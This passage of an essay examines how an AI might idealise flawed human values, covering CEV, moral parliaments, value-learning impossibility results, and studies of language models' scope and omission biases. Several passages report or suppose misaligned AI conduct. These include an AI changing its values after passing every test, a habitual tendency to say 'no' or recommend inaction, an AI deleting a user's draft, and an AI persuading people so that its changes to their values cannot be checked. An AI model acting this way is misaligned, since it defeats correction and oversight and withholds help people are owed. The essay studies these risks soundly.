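If judgements about cases always take precedence, nobody can correct one, and the AI has no way to resolve conflicts between them. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, because each pair draws attention to a different quality. Any topping the AI picks will go against one of these preferences. It could ask the person to choose from all three at once, or work out which topping they would enjoy most.

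Letting principles override our moral judgements makes it possible to correct those judgements, and Yudkowsky thinks people need such correction. He points out that racial segregation on buses is within living memory, and that people in the future may find some of our ordinary practices just as appalling. But he also warns against giving an AI a short list of principles. He compares human values to a sum with hundreds of terms, U<sub>1</sub> to U<sub>245</sub>. An AI given only the first ten would sacrifice the other 235 whenever doing so helped with those ten. "Add up everyone's welfare" is an even shorter list, and its defenders have to show that it leaves out nothing important.

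CEV gives special authority to people's views about how their desires should be corrected. Whether a desire counts depends first on whether the person would want it to. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives several reasons not to treat such views as final. People may have conflicting views about how they want to be corrected. If Harriet enjoys a colleague's failures but wishes she didn't, she has two conflicting desires, and we need a reason to give priority to the desire about her own desires. Some people would also choose a procedure that protected their present beliefs from any new information.

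In practice, people also judge procedures by their results. Carlsmith notes that if someone's favourite method of reflection implied that she should give up something she cherished, she could reasonably start to doubt the method. On this view, any of the three can be a reason to revise the others.

There is still a political argument for starting with views about correction. Arbital imagines two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants to program the other's figure into an AI, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither, but both can accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. People who disagree about aggregation might similarly agree on a fair way to settle it. The comparison has a weakness, though, because the electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, and philosophers disagree about whether value is also independent of what people think.

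### Are there moral facts to discover?

In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims express beliefs, that some of them are true, and that their truth does not depend on minds or language. For a realist, idealisation aims to make moral judgements more accurate. Dina's judgements, principles and views about correction are all evidence about how much the birds matter, and the AI should trust whichever is most reliable. She could still be wrong about the birds even if she reflected perfectly by her own standards.

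Other philosophers ground value in people's attitudes. On the version Carlsmith examines, something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. Idealisation then determines what is valuable instead of detecting it. If Carla, who counts foreigners' lives at zero, still did so after being fully idealised, a realist could call this a distortion, but on the attitude-based view she would not be mistaken about what is valuable relative to her.

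Yudkowsky's theory combines features of both. It holds that what is right is whatever follows from extrapolating Dina's present way of deciding, so a drug that made her indifferent to birds would not make their deaths matter less. Arbital compares moral judgement to counting apples. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add one. Dina can be wrong about what follows from her way of deciding, just as she can miscount apples. But an agent with a completely different way of deciding would not be making a mistake if the result left it unmoved.

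### Who decides what counts as an error?

If the AI's designers tell it to remove scope neglect, they have already decided that numbers should count. The idealised Dina will then support aggregation only because the designers built it into her. Carlsmith makes this objection to idealisation in general. Many theories give the ideal person a vivid imagination and a calm mind, but the facts alone don't show why calm judgements should outrank heated ones. If there is no independent truth about value, it is also unclear what makes something a bias. Arbital concedes that even the phrase "know more" is value-laden.

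Letting the idealised person approve the procedure doesn't help much. If someone brainwashed Dina into caring only about paperclips, she would probably approve of the brainwashing afterwards, because it taught her to pursue what she now thinks matters.

One reply is that some corrections don't require a moral stand. Fred wants the diamond, so giving him box B, which contains it, corrects a factual mistake by his own standard. Carlsmith accepts cases like this but thinks that most of the corrections people hope for go further. Telling Dina that the large programme saves 198,000 more birds helps her in the same way, but telling her that the extra birds should affect her payment takes a moral stand, unless she already thinks they should.

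Yudkowsky answers that the first procedure only has to be good enough, because the AI could use it to work out which procedure people would prefer and then switch to that one. This protects against many mistakes by the programmers. But he admits that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each of which would be preferred by its own standards.

A more modest reply is to improve people in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. Dina might begin with a good night's sleep, then take a quiet month to think, then learn some biology. No step looks dangerous, but the argument has the same structure as Norcross's chain from death to headaches. Someone who can accept every link in that chain and still reject its conclusion should also worry that a thousand reasonable steps could lead to a person whose values Dina would reject.

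### Which argument comes first?

The result might also depend on the order in which she learns things. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, and begins to read Seneca. Meeting someone else could have led this person to a different philosophy. Even if an idealised person eventually reads every book, her values may still depend on which she read first.

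Suppose Dina has no view about whether enough headaches could outweigh a death. She then reads Norcross's chain, which supports the idea, and Scanlon's case against it, in which Jones is trapped by equipment during a televised match. Say the chain triples her odds and Jones's case halves them. Starting from even odds, she ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60% confidence, whichever she reads first. New evidence works this way under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities.

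But the first argument often affects how people read the second. After accepting the chain, Dina might dismiss her sympathy for Jones as a failure to imagine large numbers. If she ignored his case completely, she would end up 75% confident. If she read about Jones first and then dismissed the chain as a trick, she would end up 33% confident.

For a realist, a difference like this shows that something has gone wrong, because the order in which Dina reads two arguments isn't evidence about headaches. The AI could have her consider them together, or simulate many orders and see which conclusion most of them produce. On an attitude-based view, both results might be legitimate. Defenders can hope that enough reflection would make the results converge. If it doesn't, they can accept that Dina's values are partly indeterminate and act only on what the different versions of her agree about.

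CEV includes something like the second option. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to describe an extrapolation that could go several ways, and he wants the AI to keep options open until people have actually decided. Carlsmith also thinks that imagining improved versions of yourself can be useful, but that you have to choose how much authority to give them. An AI that followed this approach could show Dina where each path leads but would leave the choice to her.

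### What debunking does to an AI's goal

Simulating many orders won't help if people start with a moral sense that evolution has distorted. In the working paper *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask how evolutionary debunking arguments should affect the choice of an AI's values. Their answer depends partly on the kind of goal we give the AI.

If the goal is to satisfy human preferences, a debunking argument matters when people would want the AI to take it into account. If the goal is the outcome of some procedure, such as a vote, the argument might change how people vote, who should have a vote, or whether the procedure is fair. If the goal is a moral standard, the argument might remove a value from that standard. It might also add values we had dismissed, because being less confident in our own values is a reason to take those more seriously.

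Dale and Saad show that grounding value in attitudes doesn't always avoid the problem. One might expect it to, since evolution can't have led people away from the truth about value if their attitudes determine it. But suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, and that what is right for her is whatever she would accept with full information. If learning how her belief about wasting food evolved would lead her to abandon it, then its history counts against it on her own theory.

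They then describe several ways an AI could respond badly to debunking arguments. If its designers kept these arguments out of its training, it might encounter them later and change its values after passing every test. If they trained it to accept some of them, it might apply them too broadly. For example, it might correctly conclude that people give animals too little weight because humans evolved to favour their own group, but then apply the same reasoning to friends and family and give up a kind of partiality it should have kept. An AI might even look for arguments against whichever of its values were hardest to satisfy.

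Dale and Saad conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much, provided that people can correct it later. Responding badly to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and even a good response wouldn't make an already dangerous AI safe. This is a good argument for caution with very powerful systems, but a weaker one for an AI that only helps Dina choose a charity, because she can stop using it.

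*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* treats the evolution of morality as a foundation for an AI's values rather than a threat to them. It proposes an alternative to CEV based on the biology of how social animals came to have moral intuitions. A debunker would reply that this explains why we have these intuitions without showing that any of them are right.

### A parliament of moral views

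An AI that doesn't know which moral view is correct could use Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which treats moral theories as parties and gives more votes to those that seem more likely to be true. Suppose full aggregation gets 40 votes, limited aggregation gets 35, and 25 go to the strongest-claim view, on which we should always help the person with the most at stake. As before, a death has a strength of 100, a lost arm 10 and a headache 0.001.

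| Choice | Full aggregation (40) | Limited aggregation (35) | Strongest claim (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life or cure a billion headaches | Headaches | Life | Life |
| Save one life or 1,000 arms | Arms | Arms | Life |
| Save 2,000 birds, or those and 198,000 more at the same cost | All 200,000 | All 200,000 | All 200,000 |

By simple majority, the parliament votes 60 to 40 to save the life rather than prevent the headaches, and 75 to 25 to save the arms rather than the life. Both results match limited aggregation, even though it has only 35 votes, because it lies between the other two views and one of them sides with it on each choice.

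Other rules produce different results. If the AI follows only the most likely theory, which is full aggregation, the headaches win. They also win if the AI multiplies each theory's share of the votes by the difference in value between the two options under that theory. Full aggregation values the headaches at 1,000,000 and the life at 100, so 40% of the difference is nearly 400,000. The other two theories value the life at 100 and the headaches at nothing, which gives them a combined weight of 60. This calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in every theory, which nobody knows how to establish. That assumption gives the most influence to whichever theory uses the largest numbers.

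Bostrom's model also lets a party use more of its influence on the issues it cares about most. Suppose each party has twice its votes to divide between the first two choices. Under full aggregation, much more is at stake in the headaches choice, so that party casts all 80 of its votes there. If the other parties divide theirs evenly, the headaches win 80 to 60. But if the strongest-claim party also casts all 50 of its votes on that choice, the life wins 85 to 80. The result therefore depends on tactics as well as on which theories seem likely.

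According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg found a much more serious problem with bargaining in the original model, in which the parties negotiate knowing that a random one will become dictator if they can't agree. Suppose 1% of the delegates want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If negotiations fail, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore let the 1% have almost everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to make a random dictator the fallback in negotiations.

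Dale and Saad propose a parliament whose members are AIs instead of moral theories. They would make the AIs think in different ways, on the assumption that the same bad argument is unlikely to mislead all of them, and let the parliament act only when most or all of its members agree. For example, they suggest training three copies of the language model GPT-4 to hold different moral views, then showing them invented evidence that evolution explains our belief that early death is bad. The AIs would vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. Dale and Saad don't report running this test, so it is unclear how well such a parliament would resist bad arguments.

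If we required unanimity in the table's three cases, the AI would save all 200,000 birds but do nothing in the other two. In one, the person would die and the headaches would continue. In the other, the person would die and a thousand people would lose their arms. Yet every party prefers some rescue to none. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach is less suitable when delay is dangerous, as in combat or on a motorway. Delay is often dangerous in rescues too. The parliament could agree in advance on what to do when it can't agree, for example by following the majority, but that would weaken the protection unanimity provides.

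### Two ways to be wrong

An AI that keeps Dina's $80 may preserve a bias, while an AI that changes it may remove something she values. Let p be the chance that her judgement is a distortion, B the loss from keeping it if it is one, and V the loss from correcting it if it is not. Keeping the judgement has the lower expected loss if

p × B < (1 − p) × V

Suppose we are 80% confident that a judgement is a distortion, and that keeping a distortion or removing a genuine value would each cause a loss of one unit a year. If people would notice and fix a distortion after 10 years, but a lost value would stay lost for 1,000, then keeping the judgement has an expected loss of 8 units and correcting it has an expected loss of 200. We should keep it, even though we think it is probably a distortion. If either mistake would last 10 years, the expected losses would be 8 and 2, and if either would last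 1,000 years, they would be 800 and 200. In both of these cases, we should correct the judgement.

This supports Dale and Saad's caution only when a bias is easier to reverse than the loss of a value, and it may not be. An AI that controlled a great deal could make its designers' scope neglect permanent just as easily as their enthusiasm for aggregation. Even if people later fixed the bias, that wouldn't bring back the birds that died in the meantime. The two sides will also disagree about the size of each loss. On the aggregative benchmark, B grows with every bird the AI fails to save, while someone whose concern levels off will count most of those birds as a small loss.

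It is also hard to tell when a value has gone missing. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV system, look at the future it has planned, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they override the plan, they keep a value that we think they should outgrow. If they refuse to look, they won't notice if the system has gone wrong and is about to turn the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look at the result and tell the programmers only yes or no. This makes it harder for the programmers to rewrite the future to suit themselves, but that person could still reject a better future out of the same horror.

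Mistakes may be easier to recover from if the AI changes what it does before it tries to change what people think. It could add money to Dina's $80 this year and stop next year if she objected. If it first persuaded her that her old judgement was foolish, she might never object, and we couldn't tell whether it had corrected her mistake or removed one of her values.

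## Learning values from flawed judgements, and what language models have learned

Before an AI can idealise Dina's values, it has to find out what they are. Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or ratings. The AI could infer Dina's values from her payments if she always chose what best served those values. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, it has to infer both her values and her mistakes from the same payments, and it can explain any payment by changing its assumptions about either.

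### Two explanations of the same payments

Go back to the Dina who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, and leave aside what she can afford. On a misperception account, she values every bird at 4 cents, but large numbers barely register with her. If m(n) is the number that registers when n birds are at stake, she pays

W(n) = $0.04 × m(n), where m(n) = 2,000 × (n / 2,000)<sup>0.0207</sup>

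On a flat-value account, she takes in the number correctly, but her concern hardly grows with it:

W(n) = V(n) = $80 × (n / 2,000)<sup>0.0207</sup>

| Birds saved | Number that registers, if she misperceives | Payment on either account | Value to her, if she misperceives | Value to her, if value is nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | 2,098 | $84 | $800 | $84 |
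| 200,000 | 2,200 | $88 | $8,000 | $88 |

The two formulas predict the same payment for every number of birds, so asking her about 5,000 or 50,000 would not show which is right. But the misperception account implies that 200,000 birds are worth 100 times as much to her as 2,000, while the flat-value account implies that they are worth 1.1 times as much. An AI acting for her needs to know which account is right. Suppose one charity can save 2,000 birds for $40, another can save 200,000 for $100, and she will support only one. The AI should choose the large rescue if she misperceives numbers. If her value is nearly flat, it should choose the small one, because the large one costs $12 more than it is worth to her.

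The add-up test can distinguish these two accounts, because Dina would pay about as much again for a second rescue if she misperceives numbers, but not if her value is nearly flat. But she would also pay again if she were buying moral satisfaction, which is not a mistake. Paying again would therefore count against nearly flat value without showing that she misperceives numbers.

### Why watching longer does not settle it

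Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem never goes away. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all of her biases. Her behaviour π is whatever the planner produces:

p(R) = π

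They assume the AI knows what she would do in every possible situation, so it could predict her answer to any test a researcher gave her. Even then, every reward function fits her behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. Without some assumption about the planner, the AI also has no safe option. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

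Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, and they find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to Dina, they are:

- She values nothing, and naming these sums is just what she does.
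- She values naming exactly the sums she names, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to name any sums but these, and she always does what she wants least.

Any explanation of Dina's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a line or two to the description. An explanation we would accept has to add much more, because human biases are so specific. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against the sensible explanation. It also gives almost no reason to choose between a Dina who wants birds to live and one who wants them dead but always acts against her own aims, since reversing both the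 values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

The proof that any values fit is short and hard to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations must be longer, and this depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. But the first result is enough to show that an AI needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get that assumption from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people constantly make them about one another and often agree. For example, nobody thinks Dina is paying $80 because she wants birds dead. People agree much less about whether a nearly flat payment is a mistake, which is what the AI needs an assumption about here.

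Dina's own opinion would not settle the matter, because the AI would still have to decide which of her opinions to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people's views of their own values and rationality change with the order of the questions, and sometimes change again after an argument.

It could also look at how she reached her answer. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to lose because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read her thoughts could tell which goal she had. In Dina's case, a record of her thinking might show that she never used the number. That would count against the flat-value account, on which she does take the number in.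 It still wouldn't show that she values every bird equally, because people can leave out a number whether or not they care about it.

### Putting the mistake into the model

Most researchers avoid the impossibility result by assuming that people are close to rational, with random slips. In the standard version, the chance of choosing an action rises with e<sup>α × value</sup>, where a larger α means fewer slips. This assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Researchers who assume that mistakes are random slips will infer from her behaviour that she wants to smoke.

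They instead built a mistake into their model. People often discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. By this formula, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, beats $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. A person like this will make a sensible plan and abandon it when temptation is close. In one of their examples, an agent heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in there instead.

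The model infers preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. Given an agent who chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar walks, the explanations they rated highest were also about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

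Someone could do the same for the birds by building in the assumption that people barely register large numbers. The model would then estimate that Dina values each bird at 4 cents, but only because its designer had ruled out the flat-value account. Evans and colleagues also had to assume that the walker's real preference is the one she has at a distance. That assumption is easier to accept, because the people who rated the walks interpreted them in much the same way and many people regret giving in. To justify the corresponding assumption about birds, a designer would need evidence that people regret ignoring the number.

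When an AI infers someone's values from their behaviour, assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An AI that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

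Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They avoided the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is nearly rational or that the AI already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. In tests on simulated agents moving around a grid, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy they lost by using a neural network to imitate the planning. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine learning from data with what we already know about human biases.

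Shah and colleagues' idea of using tasks where the AI knows what the person wants could be applied to donations for birds. Forecasters want to be right, so an AI could learn from their forecasts how far people neglect a quantity that matters to them, then correct their charitable giving by the same amount. This requires people to treat numbers of months and numbers of birds in the same way. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases even in similar tasks, because biases probably differ between kinds of task.

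Later work has studied the limits of such inferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which wrong assumptions about behaviour still allow a sound inference, so that designers know how much error they have to remove. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what is best for them. If all we know is that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, we can in general infer only which action they prefer in each situation. An AI that watched Dina learn to pick the larger rescue could tell that she prefers it, but not whether she values it 1.1 or 100 times as much as the smaller one.

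### Ways to test or discount a judgement

An AI that only watches may be unable to detect even a simple bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how often each succeeds. She sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it appears to her to succeed with probability

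ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, options that work 80% and 30% of the time seem to her to work 78% and 48% of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased person choosing between options that really work 78% and 48% of the time. An AI that sees only her choices and doesn't know the true rates can only guess whether she is biased.

Biechy and colleagues show that an AI could detect confirmation bias by making a user's favourite option fail many times in a row. A user with this bias is more likely to dismiss a failure the more confident she is, so a confident, biased user will keep choosing the option after an unbiased one would have abandoned it. In charitable giving, the AI would have to cause rescues to fail or pretend that they had, and few donors would agree to either. The method also works only if the bias depends on what the person already believes. If Dina misperceives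 large numbers, she probably does so whatever she believes about the charity, so the result doesn't obviously apply to her.

A less intrusive approach gives suspect judgements less weight. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The usual method assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

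logistic(β × (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>))

where r is how good she really thinks each answer is, β is how reliably her choices reflect this, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. If A is better by 2 units, she prefers it 88% of the time when β is 1 but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. A low β therefore means that her choice says little about what she values.

Developers normally use one β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the chance D that each choice was biased, and set

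β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The constant θ sets where β starts to fall, and k sets how steeply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice that is 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely to be biased gets 0.02. Horter and colleagues tested this adjustment on questions about well-known biases. They arranged for the biased answer to win three out of four comparisons. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

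These results are encouraging for questions like the ones Horter and colleagues used, where one answer was correct or at least clearly less biased. They assume that people have true preferences that biases can obscure, and they include scope insensitivity among those biases. If the language model judging the comparisons also treats scope insensitivity as a bias, it will give Dina's $80 almost no weight, even if she really is satisfied once a few thousand birds are safe. The model was also wrong about some biases so consistently that Horter and colleagues used about 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out when to reverse its verdicts. Labelling examples of biased moral judgements in this way would require first deciding which moral judgements are mistakes.

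### How language models treat one named child

Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, flaws included, so their answers may show which human judgements remain after training. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of the Rokia experiments on 16 models and collected 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments. In the main experiment, a model had $5 and chose how many whole dollars to give to Save the Children after reading about either a named child or millions of hungry people.

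Raiyan reports that the models gave an average of $4.06 for the named child and $3.79 for the statistics, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations. Results varied widely between models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 favoured the child by 1.56 standard deviations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 favoured the statistics by 0.85, and two models gave the full $5 every time.

We should treat the overall figure cautiously, because it comes from a single-author preprint whose numbers aren't all consistent. The preprint's appendix divides the same 3,726 answers by temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. The average gift to the named child is $3.62 at the low temperature and $3.52 at the higher one, which is hard to reconcile with $4.06 overall. The gaps at those temperatures are 0.24 and 0.10 standard deviations. Raiyan also describes the overall effect as about twice the human one,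 citing Lee and Feeley's figure of 0.10 for single victims. But that figure is a correlation, equivalent to a gap of about 0.20 standard deviations, so the two effects are about the same size.

Changing the temperature also reversed some models' preferences. GPT-5.2 favoured the child by 0.44 standard deviations at the low temperature but favoured the statistics by 1.57 at the higher one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed in the opposite direction. It is hard to call a preference one of the model's values if a setting for randomness can reverse it.

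Raiyan argues that training on human preferences makes models favour the named child more. The best evidence is a comparison between two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B. The version trained to follow instructions favoured the child by 1.38 standard deviations, and the version without that training by 0.47. We can learn little from the only other such pair, because the trained version always gave $5 and the untrained one often failed to give a usable answer. Raiyan acknowledges that such pairs can differ in other parts of their training too. One informative pair is enough to make the idea worth testing, but not to show what this kind of training does in general.

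### What happened when the models reasoned

In another experiment, Raiyan asked some models to reason before answering. The table gives the average gifts and the gap between them in standard deviations.

| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and effective giving | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
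| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the gap. Raiyan suggests that each sentence a model writes about the child makes the next one more emotional, but did not check this against the models' written reasoning. The increase may instead come from the instruction, which was to consider the effect of the donation and the most effective use of the money. As in the original experiment, only the appeal for the child promised a result, so a model following the instruction could reasonably prefer that appeal.

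The instruction to maximise welfare removed the gap by raising the models' gifts in response to the statistics by 40 cents and their gifts to the named child by 15 cents. In the original experiments with people, deliberate thinking mostly reduced gifts to Rokia. The lesson about identifiable victims narrowed the gap for people but widened it for the models, which gave the named child as much as before and gave 18 cents less in response to the statistics. Raiyan treats these opposite effects as the same paradox.

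The models may have learned what charity appeals and psychology papers say about people. The results don't show that they inherited a human bias, since large replications have found no such effect in people. Raiyan adapted the appeals closely from the published study, and the models could define the identifiable victim effect in 94.5% of cases when asked. Every experiment except the main one also included an instruction to answer "as a person would". A model trained on text about Rokia could follow that instruction by repeating the famous result.

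Raiyan also varied the number of victims. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a scope elasticity of about −0.02. As with the Swedish appeals, a constant gift would fit the benchmark because the children would share it, so only the fall departs from the benchmark. The $5 limit also prevents a test for a proportional response, because a model that gave $3.29 for one child could give at most 52% more for three million.

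### A preference for inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas and found that the models exaggerated a different human departure, omission bias. The models recommended inaction more often than people did. Comparisons of models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely source.

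A person can reject a harmful act on principle, so stronger omission bias doesn't necessarily mean more error. But most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to hold back, and a principle about causing harm can't explain both answers. So some of the apparent moral caution seems to be a habit of saying no, which a developer could remove without taking a position on whether killing is worse than letting die.

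### An adviser who recommends paying less for more

Alexander and Kling tested six models on the Midwestern water survey, whose human respondents paid more for cleaner water but not for a larger area. They told each model that it was advising a household and asked it to vote yes or no on policies costing between $20 and $3,000 a year.

Alexander and Kling chose the role of adviser deliberately. A respondent who would pay less for a policy that delivers everything another does and more may have cognitive limits, or she may have unusual values. But they argue that an adviser who recommends paying less for such a policy has made an error. An adviser isn't expressing values of its own, so it can't defend the recommendation as a matter of taste.

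This argument is convincing as long as the household wants more of the good. The models had little information about the household beyond its size, income and location, and none of it suggested that the household would dislike cleaner rivers elsewhere. The argument also covers only violations of dominance. If an adviser told Dina to pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, the advice would not violate dominance, because she would pay more for the larger rescue. To call that advice an error, we would need to know what Dina values.

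The two weakest models failed before scope became relevant. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. On water quality, Alexander and Kling found only one case among all six models in which a model valued a better policy less than a worse one, and the difference was within the noise. The models had more trouble with area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the home watershed it contains in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

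A model can pass while responding only weakly to size. The whole region is about 25 times as large as the home watershed, but both newest models' fitted values for a one-level improvement were only about 27% higher for the region. For the other two improvements, Claude Sonnet 5 had slightly lower fitted values for the region, though not significantly. It also responded less to quality than people did. People would pay 2.3 times as much to bring their home watershed up to Level 2 as to Level 3, compared with 1.5 times for this model.

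The newest models also recommended paying far more than people would. Claude Sonnet 5 recommended about four times as much, and GPT-5.6 Terra about six times. Alexander and Kling stress that coherent answers may still be wrong. A model could give coherent answers by following a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, or because its training text included papers explaining what good survey answers look like.

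### Has a model that aggregates more been corrected?

If a dollar does the same good whether the appeal uses statistics or a named child, someone who adds up benefits will give the same to both. GPT-5.2's average preference for the statistics is therefore not necessarily a move towards aggregation. The models came closest to equal giving when instructed to maximise welfare, and Raiyan recommends giving similar instructions to AI systems that allocate resources.

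The recommendation is sensible for a charity choosing between two famine appeals. The children in both face the same kind of harm, so even a limited aggregator, who won't weigh headaches against a death, would add up their claims. An instruction to maximise total welfare can correct a mistake in this case. It is riskier in a hospital, where a system following it could treat enough headaches instead of saving a life. Many patients and doctors would object, so the system would be taking sides in a moral dispute.

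In the constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other instead of adopting a fixed framework. It adds that if a conclusion seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems. A model that followed this advice would probably refuse to act on Norcross's argument that enough headaches outweigh a death, even if it couldn't identify which step was false.

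This gives intuitions about cases a role close to the one they have in reflective equilibrium, and protects widely shared intuitions from clever arguments. It gives less guidance about Dina's $80, because shared values hardly conflict with either the claim that 200,000 birds matter more than 2,000 or the claim that a few thousand are enough. A published principle also doesn't show how a model behaves. In Raiyan's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of $2.95 to the named child and $3.00 in response to the statistics. These results fit the constitution, but they would also fit many other principles.

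To find out what training has changed, researchers could ask a model three kinds of question before and after it: how much better it is to save 200,000 birds than 2,000, whether any number of headaches outweighs a death, and whether a parent may save her own child instead of two strangers. They would need to reword each question and repeat it at several temperatures to rule out habits like saying no. If only the answer about birds moved towards the benchmark, a utilitarian, a limited aggregator and a devoted parent could all accept the change. If all three answers moved towards it, the utilitarian would consider every change a correction, but the limited aggregator and the parent would say that the model had lost something.
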